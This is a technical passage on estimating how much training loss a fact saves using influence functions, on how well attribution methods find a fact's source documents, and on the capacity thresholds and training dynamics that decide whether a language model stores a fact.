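The natural way to turn an influence function into a relevance score gives zero whichever documents one removes, if θ* is a minimum of the training loss L. This approach removes the documents that carry the fact and uses the entire training corpus as the query. The query gradient is then ∇L(θ*), which is zero at a minimum.

The fact may still be valuable. A zero gradient only means that the first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, has nothing to report. Let Δ be the shift in the parameters after removing the fact's documents and retraining. Expanding the average loss around θ* gives

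L(θ* + Δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ∇L(θ*)ᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

The increase in loss from removing the documents is therefore second order, since it depends on the curvature and the square of the shift. If G is the sum of the gradients of the removed documents, the earlier steps give Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹G, and the loss rises by about GᵀH⁻¹G / (2n²).

The rise in loss on the removed documents alone, weighted by their share of the corpus, is to first order (1/n) GᵀΔ, or GᵀH⁻¹G / n². This is exactly twice the rise over the whole corpus. Training on the fact's documents moves the parameters away from the values that best fit the other documents, so the loss on those other documents falls when the fact's documents are removed. That fall offsets half of the rise on the removed documents.

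The result holds for the 100 numbers. Removing the single 1 moves θ from 0.01 to 0, so Δ = −0.01, H = 1 and the predicted increase in loss is ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005.

| | Change in loss on each | Share of the data | Contribution to average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single one | +0.00995 | 1/100 | +0.0000995 |
| The 99 zeros | −0.00005 | 99/100 | −0.0000495 |
| All 100 numbers | | | +0.00005 |

The gross cost is 0.0000995 and the net cost is 0.00005. As with retraining, the gross cost is closer to R(f).

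A similar gain also appears in real models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the sentences that supported the facts their first model had learned. This second model got some facts right that the first had got wrong. They suggest, for instance, that removing Warsaw from the training text stopped it from competing with Prague as a prediction for the capital of the Czech Republic.

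Halving the gross figure is not a reliable way to get the net one. The factor of two holds only at a minimum, for small shifts, and for loss measured on the training text itself. A real language model has usually stopped short of a minimum, so ∇L(θ*) is not quite zero and neither is the first-order influence on total loss. But that first-order influence mostly reflects unfinished training. A web page about the museum would get credit for teaching the model a little more English grammar, which would probably outweigh its credit for giving the founding year.

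### A procedure for the gross saving

A usable estimate keeps the query narrow and brings in the rest of the corpus through the fact's frequency:

1. Collect held-out sentences that state the fact. Compute the gradient of the loss on the answer tokens only, and average over the sentences.
2. Decide which training documents carry the fact, as for retraining, and compute the gradient of each.
3. Compute each document's influence on the query, including the factor 1/n and without scaling the gradients to length one.
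4. Add up the influences. The sum estimates the loss saved per occurrence, s_f. Convert it to bits if necessary.
5. Multiply by the exposure frequency p_f, taken from corpus counts.
6. Report the product as the gross saving.

For the museum, suppose that removing a single document raises the loss on "1887" by 0.01 bits on average. With 440 documents, the saving per occurrence is 4.4 bits. If those documents are spread over 10¹² tokens, the score is 440 × 4.4 / 10¹², or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token.

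The sum in step 4 must cover a chosen set of documents, because it is zero over the whole corpus. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero, so their influences on any query do too. In the example with 100 numbers, according to the formula, removing the single 1 raises the loss on that number by 0.009801, and removing any one of the 99 zeros lowers it by 0.000099, so the 100 influences sum to zero. Adding up only the positive influences would avoid this but would count every chance overlap between gradients as support for the fact.

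Step 3 rules out some of the best search methods. TrackStar's score is a cosine, a unitless number between −1 and 1, so it can rank documents but can't be added up into bits. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) uses EK-FAC scores that do have units, where a score of 1 means that the document raised the log probability of the model's answer by 1. The paper then divides the scores by the answer's total loss to compare questions, a step that a relevance score would leave out. But scores with units are noisier in a search. When Chang and colleagues stopped scaling gradients to length one, their searches often returned long, irrelevant passages, whose gradients are large because the passages are long.

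A relevance score is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't rank the fact's documents against everything else. But most of a long document's gradient concerns other subjects, which adds noise to the sum. Computing the gradient only over the sentence that states the fact would reduce the noise but would miss whatever the surrounding text contributes.

The score also takes far less computation than searching the pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample because, they note, ranking all the data for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining did. The museum's score needs gradients for 440 documents and a few test sentences, plus a curvature estimate that can be reused for every fact. Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents.

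A more serious weakness is that the formula underestimates the scores of facts the model has learned well. Once a model predicts an answer with near certainty, the gradient on that answer is close to zero, and so is the estimated influence of every document. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues call this saturation in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022).

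Suppose a parameter controls only the probability that Anna was born in Graz rather than Linz, and training raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.99. Without text about her birthplace, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, so the text saves log₂(0.99/0.5), or 0.99 bits per occurrence. For each statement of the fact, the gradient at the end of training is −0.01 and the curvature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Adding up the influences of all the statements gives 0.01²/0.0099 = 0.0101 in natural-log units, or 0.015 bits. This estimate is almost 70 times too small, and it is the same whether the corpus states the fact ten times or ten thousand, because the total gradient and curvature both grow in proportion to the number of statements.

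The error arises because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to the removal of all the evidence. It also treats the effect of removing a group as the sum of the effects of removing its members. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that a first-order approximation assumes this additivity. The assumption is poor for a fact with hundreds of statements, since a model can lose any one of them without much effect but not all of them.

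One remedy is to use gradients from throughout training. TracIn, an older method, adds up how much the training steps on a document lowered the query's loss, usually estimated from a few saved copies of the model. Some of these copies date from before the model had learned the fact, when the gradients were still large. However, TracIn doesn't estimate what would have happened without the document, so a document gets full credit even if the model would have learned the fact from other documents.

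### How well the methods find a fact's documents

Most published tests of attribution on facts treat it as a search problem. The researchers know or can check which training texts state a fact, and they test whether the method ranks those texts near the top. The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the language model. It scores texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average over queries of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first correct text. A query therefore scores 1 if that text is ranked first and 1/2 if it is ranked second.

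| Study | Facts and model | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Real facts, mT5-base | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Invented facts, mT5-base | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Park and colleagues | Real facts, mT5-small | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Chang and colleagues | Real facts, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Akyürek and colleagues further trained a pretrained model on sentences that state facts, and tested only facts that it answered correctly after this training but not before. For each fact, they measured how well TracIn identified the right sentences in a small pool containing all of them and about 300 others. Chang and colleagues searched everything their model had trained on. They also show how much pool size matters. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, scored 0.401 when they ran it with 300 wrong candidates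 per fact, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences in the collection as candidates.

The invented facts, on which gradient methods scored perfectly, differ from real ones in two ways. The model couldn't have known them beforehand, so there is no saturation, and no other text hints at them. Akyürek and colleagues also gave each invented name several spellings, which made keyword search harder. Gradient methods can evidently find a fact's source when the fact has only one kind of source and the model has just learned it. Facts in a pretraining corpus rarely meet either condition.

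Chang and colleagues also measured influence more directly, by giving their finished model one more training step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Passages that TrackStar ranked in the top ten raised it by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's top ten. In a separate search over Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90%, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%.

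TrackStar is therefore worse than keyword search at finding statements of a fact and better at finding text that changes the model's answer. The second result should be discounted somewhat, because gradient methods choose passages whose gradients overlap with the answer's, and a single training step changes the answer's probability roughly in proportion to that overlap. The step also starts from a fully trained model. If the model has already learned the fact, a plain statement of it will have little effect, although the same statement may have had a large effect earlier in training.

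Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's responses to 40 factual questions, half of which the model got wrong. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Those 500 are the top 0.01%, so this is much better than chance. The misses are hard to interpret because the 5 million documents are a sample from a much larger corpus and may not state every answer clearly. The ranking also reflects influence on the full response, including its phrasing, not just on the answer.

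The two larger studies disagree about whether the match improves with model size. Chang and colleagues found that it improved from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and also over the course of training. Ruis and colleagues found that it was worse for the larger model, falling from 55% to 30%. With 40 questions per model, that drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably not pure chance. But the two sets had only 16 questions in common, so the choice of questions could explain part of the drop.

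### Estimation error or indirect evidence

When an influence method ranks a document highly that doesn't state the fact, either the estimate is wrong or the document did help the model predict the answer. If the estimates are wrong for these documents, they may be just as wrong for the documents that do state the fact, so the sum in step 4 is unreliable. If the indirect influence is real, the sum may be accurate, but it leaves out some of the documents the model learned from.

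Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that indirect influence is real. They chose 50 queries that a small model answered correctly after further training on short Wikipedia summaries, then repeated that training with some of the summaries removed. Removing the summaries that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 34%. Removing the ones that stated the facts reduced it by only 12%, and removing the ones that BM25 ranked highest reduced it by 10%. Errors in TRAK's estimates can't explain the drop in accuracy, because it was measured by retraining. Park and colleagues suggest that models combine several facts, such as the largest pyramid being in Giza and Giza being in Egypt, or learn from sentence patterns. For example, "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" may help a model predict that a person from Korea is Korean. However, the model had only about 300 million parameters and had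 already been pretrained on other text, so the effect may be a different size in a large model's pretraining.

For the prompt stating that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage TrackStar found in C4 is about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. That passage could plausibly teach a model to associate the name with the country. For the prompt stating that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertises a podcast about comics and films and has no visible connection to cars or Detroit. Chang and colleagues say that entirely irrelevant passages like this are relatively rare, and that 62% of the top-ranked passages contain at least part of the answer's name.

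In the most controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 10 sentences. It learned 20.5% of them, or about 660. They then trained a second model without the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer of a learned fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the two names, unless that name was very common. The second model got 261 of the learned facts wrong but still got about 400 right, even though nearly all the direct evidence for them had been removed. Some of these correct answers may be educated guesses and others may come from sentences the filter missed, but a model can clearly often answer correctly from text that doesn't state the fact.

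The influence test used only the 261 facts that the second model lost, along with 52 from a similar experiment on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one. At best, 26% of the top ten sentences contained both the subject and the answer for the Wikipedia model, and 35% did for the Common Corpus model. TrackStar did best on facts and GradSim did worst. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 19% of the top ten sentences contained both and 66% contained only one.

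These percentages are low for a search tool but far above chance. If 50 sentences in a pool of 5 million contain both names, a random choice would find one 0.001% of the time. Sentences containing the fact also supported the right answer more, on average, than other sentences did. This average matters more for a relevance score than the top ten results do, because the score only adds up the influence of documents containing the fact.

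The 66% is consistent with both explanations. The removed sentences had determined whether the model got these facts right, so we would expect them to rank highly. But the removed text included many sentences with only one of the names, and the test counts those as misses even where they helped. Part of the 66% is certainly an artefact. In the same top-ten lists, 22% of the sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to length one, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. The study also used only one training run per corpus, and influence estimates are sensitive to random variation between runs.

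The results support both explanations. Park and colleagues established by retraining that indirect influence is real, and the removal experiments in Persian are consistent with this. The podcast and the date fragments are equally clear examples of estimation error. None of the studies shows how much of the mismatch each explanation accounts for.

Even where the indirect influence is real, much of it doesn't belong in the fact's score. A passage that only makes "Addis Ababa" a more likely answer to any question about an Ethiopian is background information. It improves the guess of a predictor that lacks the fact, so it reduces how much loss the fact itself can save. But some passages let the model deduce the answer, and whether to include those in the sum is the same choice as in retraining.

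A direct test of the procedure would compare the summed influence of a fact's documents with the rise in loss after removing them and retraining. Park and colleagues use a general version of this test. They train many models on random subsets of the data and compute the rank correlation between the attribution method's predictions of the models' losses, or other outputs, and the actual values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, TRAK reached a correlation of about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. To test facts this way, one could train several models, each without a random half of a long list of facts, and measure their losses. The correlation could be high even if all the estimates were too small, as they would be under saturation, so the test should also compare the predicted and measured savings in bits.

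## From a fact's score to whether a model learns it

The relevance score measures how much loss a fact could save, but a positive score does not ensure that a model stores the fact. A model can hold only a limited amount of information, so each fact competes for space with other facts, grammar, style and everything else that helps predict text. Gu and colleagues worked out what an ideal learner would keep under this limit. Their theory implies that the learner ranks facts by the loss they save per bit of storage, and that a model of a given size leaves out any fact below a certain frequency, however long it trains.

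### How much a model can hold

A model's capacity is the number of bits it can store about the training distribution. Gu and colleagues define it as the mutual information between the trained model and the distribution, which is how much examining the model would reduce someone's uncertainty about the distribution. A model with N parameters of b bits each can store at most bN bits.

Real models hold less. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled sets of simple facts like "the capital of the USA is Washington, D.C." and found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This figure stayed the same when each parameter had only 8 bits, so the models used about a quarter of the theoretical maximum. At this rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia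 and textbooks combined.

But a web corpus contains much besides facts, and the other material takes up capacity too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the ratio of useful to useless text affects how much knowledge a model stores. Starting each document with the name of its source, such as wikipedia.org, significantly increased that amount. They explain that models can learn which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritize them.

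### Loss saved per bit of storage

Gu and colleagues write F(M) for the lowest expected loss that any learner with a capacity of M bits can reach. They start with a corpus whose only learnable content is a set of independent facts, each with the same exposure frequency p. In that case

F(M) = C + p × max(H_tot − M, 0),

where H_tot is the total entropy of the answers and C is the loss with unlimited capacity. For example, a thousand facts with 6-bit answers have a total entropy of 6,000 bits. If each fact comes up at one position in a million, a learner with room for 1,500 bits has a loss of 0.0045 bits per token above the minimum. Every further bit of capacity lowers the loss by 10⁻⁶, whichever fact the learner spends it on.

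The saving per bit is the same for every fact because a longer answer costs more to store in the same proportion as it saves more loss. A fact with an H-bit answer has a score of p × H and takes H bits to store, so it saves p per bit stored. If the facts have different frequencies, the learner should therefore store the most frequent first, and this order can differ from the order of their scores:

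| | 20-bit fact | 4-bit fact |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure frequency | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Relevance score, bits per token | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Capacity needed | 20 bits | 4 bits |
| Loss saved per bit stored | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The 20-bit fact's score is two and a half times as high, but an ideal learner stores the 4-bit fact first. If only 20 bits of capacity are free, storing the 20-bit fact alone saves 2 × 10⁻⁸ bits per token, while storing the 4-bit fact and 16 bits of the 20-bit fact saves 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

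The theorem covers only facts of equal frequency, so this ranking is an inference from it. The inference is fairly safe for independent facts, because the amounts of information a model holds about each one cannot add up to more than its capacity. It also assumes that a learner can store part of an answer, such as the century of a date without the year. If the learner in the example had to store each answer whole or not at all, it would do better to fill its 20 bits with the longer fact.

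The saving per bit stored equals the exposure frequency only if the fact fully determines the answer each time it comes up. Suppose a birthplace takes 10 bits to store. Knowing it saves 10 bits at one position in 10⁹, where the text states the birthplace, and 1 bit at one position in 10⁸, where the text names a local school or football club. Its score is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each bit stored. Counting only explicit statements of the birthplace would give half that saving per bit, while counting every position where the fact helps would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, over five times too high. The general measure is therefore the score divided by the number of bits the fact takes to store.

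### The threshold frequency

Next, Gu and colleagues mix the facts with web text. Facts make up a share r of the corpus, and each fact has frequency p within that share. They assume that the best achievable loss on web text follows a power law in capacity M, C + A × M^(−α), where A and α are constants and C is again the loss with unlimited capacity. The loss falls steeply at first and then levels off, because the learner stores the most valuable regularities first. The threshold follows in three steps.

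1. Start with a learner that spends all M bits on web text. Taking away its least valuable bit raises the loss on web text by αA / M^(α+1), which is the slope of the curve. Web text makes up 1 − r of the corpus, so the overall loss rises by (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1).
2. Spending that bit on a fact lowers the overall loss by f = r × p, the fact's frequency in the whole corpus.
3. The exchange is worthwhile only if f is greater than (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1).

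If facts are a small share of the corpus, 1 − r is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is

f_thres ≈ αA / M^(α+1).

The threshold therefore falls as model size to the power −(α+1), assuming capacity is proportional to the number of parameters. A larger model has already stored the more valuable regularities of web text, so using its last bit of capacity on another one saves less loss, and a rarer fact can be worth storing instead.

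The museum's founding year came up 440 times in 10¹² tokens, a frequency of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a model's threshold were 10⁻⁹, an ideal learner of that size would leave the year out, even though the fact has a positive score and takes only 7 bits, because using those bits for something else would save more loss.

The theory also predicts a sudden change, which Gu and colleagues call a phase transition, for a set of equally frequent facts. The learner stores none of them below a critical capacity, and all of them once its capacity exceeds that value by H_tot, the capacity needed to store every fact. The proof assumes that the facts and the web text share no information, and that training makes the best possible use of the learner's capacity.

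### Tests with invented biographies

To test the prediction, Gu and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web pages, and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. A model had to complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" with exactly the right answer.

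These are the results for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give about 0.4%.

| Biographies as a share of training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model had enough total capacity to store all the biographies. The five attributes of one person contain about 46 bits, so all 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold about 140 million. According to the theory, the failures occurred because using the same capacity for web text reduced the loss more.

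With biographies at 20% of the text, training the model for 16 times as long barely helped. Accuracy stayed near zero even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. It also stayed near zero for a model with 410 million parameters after about 200 exposures to each of 1.28 million biographies. Similar transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, so the transitions do not arise merely from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

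Removing some of the biographies helped much more. At 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model answered 0.4% of questions correctly after training on all 1.28 million biographies. The researchers then kept the share of text at 20% but used fewer people, so each biography appeared more often. They still tested the model on all 1.28 million people, including those left out of training. The last column estimates its accuracy on the people it trained on, assuming that it could only guess about the others:

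| Biographies used | Accuracy on all 1.28 million people | Estimated accuracy on the people used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 1.2% | about 2% |
| 720,000 | 39.8% | about 70% |
| 640,000 | 37.5% | about 75% |
| 320,000 | 23.5% | about 93% |

Raising each biography's frequency by about a ninth, by going from 800,000 people to 720,000, took accuracy on the people used from almost nothing to about 70%. In bits per token, the total that the biographies could save is the same in every row, because fewer people each come up proportionally more often. The total score of the biographies therefore cannot explain the difference, whereas the frequency of each one can. (With 320,000 people, the model learned nearly all of them, but they made up only a quarter of those it was tested on.)

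Most experiments used a single training run each because of the cost. Gu and colleagues expect less sharp transitions in real datasets such as Wikipedia, which mix simple facts with material that is harder to learn.

### Limited capacity or slow learning

A model can also fail to learn a fact because it has not yet learned how to look facts up. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) warns that too little data, too limited a representation and unfinished training can all produce similar learning curves. The theory of Gu and colleagues covers only the limit on what a model can represent, because it assumes that training is complete.

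Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied the training process in *How do language models learn facts?*. Their main model had 44 million parameters, not counting its token embeddings, and trained only on synthetic biographies, so none of its capacity went to web text. Learning went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as which cities were the most frequent birthplaces. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal predictor would reach using only those overall frequencies, without any information about individuals. Finally, it began to learn about particular people.

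The loss at the plateau is the hedging baseline in the definition of the relevance score. But models became less well calibrated as soon as they began to learn about individuals, making confident wrong predictions about people who had never appeared in training. A trained model that lacks a fact may therefore have a higher loss than the ideal predictor that lacks it, in which case learning the fact would save more loss than the ideal score implies.

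During the plateau, the model was developing attention patterns that let it use a person's name when predicting an attribute. Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens. To test whether the need to develop these patterns was delaying learning, the researchers trained a new model from scratch with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau.

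The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because the model could build the lookup mechanism on the people who appeared often and then use it for the rest. Training on a small group first and on everyone afterwards also increased the knowledge in the final model. Whether a model learns a rare fact in a limited training run can therefore depend on how often unrelated facts appear, which the fact's own score does not measure.

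A long plateau is another possible explanation for the results of Gu and colleagues. It fits the experiment with fewer biographies, since having fewer people shortens the plateau, but it fits the effect of the mixing ratio less well. If a model needed a fixed number of exposures to each biography, halving the biographies' share of the text would double the training required. Gu and colleagues found this pattern only when the share was above about 40%. Below that, the training required grew much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as long as even an exponential fit to the higher shares predicted.

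The effect of model size also fits the capacity explanation better. With the same text and amount of training, models above a critical size learned the biographies and smaller ones did not, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that the length of the transition depended more on the data than on model size. But larger models may also learn more from each exposure, so these experiments do not fully separate the two causes.

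A model can also lose a fact it has stored. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model only on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop. A model may therefore lack a fact that was above its threshold for most of pretraining, particularly if later training used very different text.

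### What a tenfold larger model gains

Gu and colleagues measured how the threshold changes with model size in a separate experiment. They divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, from very common to very rare, and made biographies 1% of the training text. For each model, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the most common group with accuracy below 80%.

On a log-log plot, the threshold fell along a nearly straight line as model size grew, with an exponent of 1.152. The theory predicts an exponent of α + 1. The researchers measured α separately, from how the loss on FineWeb-Edu fell with model size, and got about 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of about 1.283. The agreement is good for such a simple theory, though the difference grows over large changes in size. For a model ten times larger, the theory predicts a threshold about 19 times lower (10^1.283), while the measured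 exponent gives one about 14 times lower (10^1.152).

Suppose a model needs a fact to appear 10,000 times in 10¹³ tokens, a threshold frequency of 10⁻⁹. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large would need about 700 appearances, a frequency of 7 × 10⁻¹¹, so it would learn the museum's founding year. To learn the village's altitude, which appears once in 10¹³ tokens, a model would have to be about 3,000 times as large as the original. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested and ignores the difficulty of learning anything from a single exposure.

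Gu and colleagues looked for the same relationship in existing models, using about 14,000 questions from the PopQA dataset. They did not have counts from the training data, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often each fact appears. They defined the threshold as roughly the lowest popularity above which a model still answered 60% of all questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, the logarithm of this threshold generally fell linearly with the logarithm of model size, though the slope differed between families.

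The relationship is too loose to infer much about a single model from it. Gu and colleagues fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size from its threshold. The estimate was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. Page views are also an imperfect substitute for frequency, because interest in a page may rise without the training corpus containing more text about its subject.

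### Two other accounts of what a model keeps

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, networks also learn in order of usefulness. The model divides what a network learns into indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, and a piece is more useful the more it lowers the average loss. To derive how loss depends on model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every piece takes up the same number of parameters. Under that assumption, ranking pieces by total saving gives the same order as ranking them by saving per bit. Without it, the orders can differ, as they do for the 20-bit and 4-bit facts, where the 20-bit fact ranks first by total saving but second by saving per bit.

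The two theories nevertheless lead to the same threshold formula. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common piece occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network with N parameters can hold a number of pieces proportional to N, so the rarest piece it learns has a frequency proportional to N^(−(α+1)). They derive a power law for the loss from these frequencies, whereas Gu and colleagues assume the power law and derive the threshold.

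In the quantization model, the amount of data also limits what a network can learn. If a network needs τ examples to learn a piece and the training set contains D examples, the piece must have a frequency of at least τ/D. Ten times as much data lowers this threshold tenfold, if the model has room. A fact must therefore pass the higher of two thresholds, one set by the size of the model and the other by the amount of training.

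Michaud and colleagues tested their account on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to report whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. Networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent, and the loss on each one fell abruptly once the network or the dataset was large enough. The order was noisier when they varied the size of the network than when they varied the size of the dataset, possibly because random initial parameters affected which subtasks a network learned.

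Dalla Riva arrives at a saving-per-bit rule by putting a price on complexity instead of a limit. An encoding of the world pays β for each bit of information it keeps, in addition to its prediction loss. Suppose it could either merge two groups of world states or keep them apart. It should keep them apart if

E_C[JS(C)] > β × h(λ).

The left side is the average prediction loss saved by distinguishing the two groups, expressed as a Jensen–Shannon divergence. On the right, λ is the first group's share of the two groups' combined probability, and h(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ) is the average number of bits needed to record which group is the real one.

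In the earlier example with two equally likely states, telling them apart saved 0.00053 bits per token. Recording the state takes 1 bit, so the distinction is worth keeping if β is below 0.00053. If the first state instead had a probability of only 0.1, the distinction's score would fall by 60%, to a saving of 0.00021 bits per token. But recording the state would take only 0.47 bits on average, so the threshold for β would fall by only 15%, to 0.00045.

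As β rises, the distinction with the lowest ratio of saving to cost is merged away first. In effect, β plays the same role as the value of the last bit used for web text in Gu and colleagues' work. (This comparison is an inference and does not come from either paper.) Each merger changes the savings and costs of the remaining distinctions, so the initial ratios do not determine the whole order. In exact calculations on small language corpora, the rule correctly predicted every merger for Dante's *Commedia* and all but one for the *Communist Manifesto*.

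Dalla Riva stresses that ordinary training does not explicitly minimise this combination of loss and complexity. The result shows what a pressure towards simplicity would remove, but not how strong that pressure is in a real language model. A weak distinction also doesn't have to vanish, because a network could store it in directions that overlap with other features, where later layers can read it only with some noise.

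### Sharp thresholds and smooth curves

Sharp thresholds for single facts can still produce the gradual rise in accuracy that Kandpal and colleagues found, if the facts have different thresholds or frequencies.

As models grow, the threshold falls, so they learn rarer facts. With the measured exponent, each tenfold increase in model size lowers the threshold by 1.15 powers of ten. If the frequencies of the facts in a question set were spread evenly on a log scale over about seven powers of ten, each tenfold increase would bring another 16% of the facts above the threshold. Li measured a gain of about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase. However, the spread of seven powers of ten was chosen to match that gain, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible.

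A single model's accuracy also rises gradually with the document count, which is harder to explain. BLOOM-176B went from 25% at around 10 relevant documents to 55% at around 10,000. If every fact had the same threshold, accuracy would jump from the level of guessing to nearly 100% at that count. On the threshold account, about 30% of the questions must have had thresholds between around 10 and 10,000 documents, and most of the remaining 45% must have had higher ones or failed for another reason.

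We should expect some of this variation, because document counts measure frequency only roughly and facts differ in how much loss they save per bit. Related facts can also interfere with each other. Li cites work on "knowledge overshadowing", in which popular knowledge suppresses less popular knowledge. But a gradual curve would also appear if models learned each fact gradually, so we can't conclude from the curve alone that single facts have sharp thresholds.

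In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models or model variants to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system compared the titles, authors and other details with real publications and gave each reference a score from 0 to 1. They used the number of published works on a topic as a rough measure of how much training text covered it.

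For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ S + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across the four model families, and 74% to 94% within single families. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, a tenfold larger model scored about 0.22 higher.

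Smith and colleagues explain the S-shaped curve with a different kind of threshold. If a network stores more facts than it has separate directions, the facts overlap, and recalling one brings some interference from the others. A model recalls a fact if the fact's signal, which grows with its frequency, is stronger than this interference. Larger models have less interference, so the threshold falls gradually with model size. Because frequencies follow a power law, the share of facts recalled then rises smoothly. Smith and colleagues say that this account motivates the curve but that they did not derive the curve from it, and that the data are consistent with this form but do not rule out others.

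The interference account also implies that the threshold falls as a power of model size, but not necessarily as steeply. If the signal is proportional to frequency, and the number of available directions is proportional to model size, the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. A model ten times larger would then have a threshold about 3 times lower, whereas Gu and colleagues measured one 14 times lower. But Smith and colleagues cannot measure either of these relationships separately, and different relationships could produce the steeper fall. Their results therefore don't show whether competition for capacity or interference is responsible. The number of works on a topic is also a poor measure of how often any one reference appears, because a larger literature repeats some references but also adds many new ones.

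Following single predictions or uniform sets of facts gives more direct evidence of how sharp the change is. The biographies used by Gu and colleagues all had the same frequency, so an ideal learner should store all of them within a narrow range of mixing ratios. With the nominal capacity of 140 million bits and α = 0.283, the ratio of biographies to web text would have to rise by only about 15% for the learner to go from storing the first biography to storing the last. In the experiment, that ratio more than doubled as biographies went from 25% of the text to 45%, and accuracy still reached only 58%. Accuracy rose steeply, but over a much wider range of ratios than the theory predicts for an ideal learner.

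A single jump is even less evident in real text. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens on which the loss fell abruptly at one model size, but these were exceptions. This doesn't rule out sharp thresholds for facts, since most tokens seem to depend on several pieces of knowledge. For a particular fact, though, the threshold frequency is better treated as a rough guide to where learning becomes likely than as a strict cutoff.

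## Using the score to test whether a model stores more than prediction rewards

If a language model stores only what helps it predict text, a probe should find less information about facts with lower relevance scores. If the model stores information about the world whether or not doing so lowers its loss, some low-scoring facts should be as easy to read from its activations as high-scoring ones. A researcher can test these predictions by probing for many facts of the same kind whose scores differ by several powers of ten.

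### The protocol

1. Choose a question with thousands of answers, such as the latitude of each town, and pick subjects ranging from very common to very rare.
2. Estimate each fact's score from corpus counts, and check a few of the estimates by retraining.
3. Match the facts for difficulty, so that the low-scoring ones are not also harder to guess or to read.
4. Record the model's activations as it reads each subject's name in a neutral sentence, and train a probe to predict the answer from them. Test the probe on subjects left out of its training.
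5. Repeat the probing with three controls: shuffled labels, an untrained network and plain word embeddings.
6. Plot the information that the activations add to the best control against the score, with the score on a logarithmic scale.
7. Draw the same curve for facts of a different kind that other text could hardly imply. Look for facts that the probe decodes better than this curve predicts.

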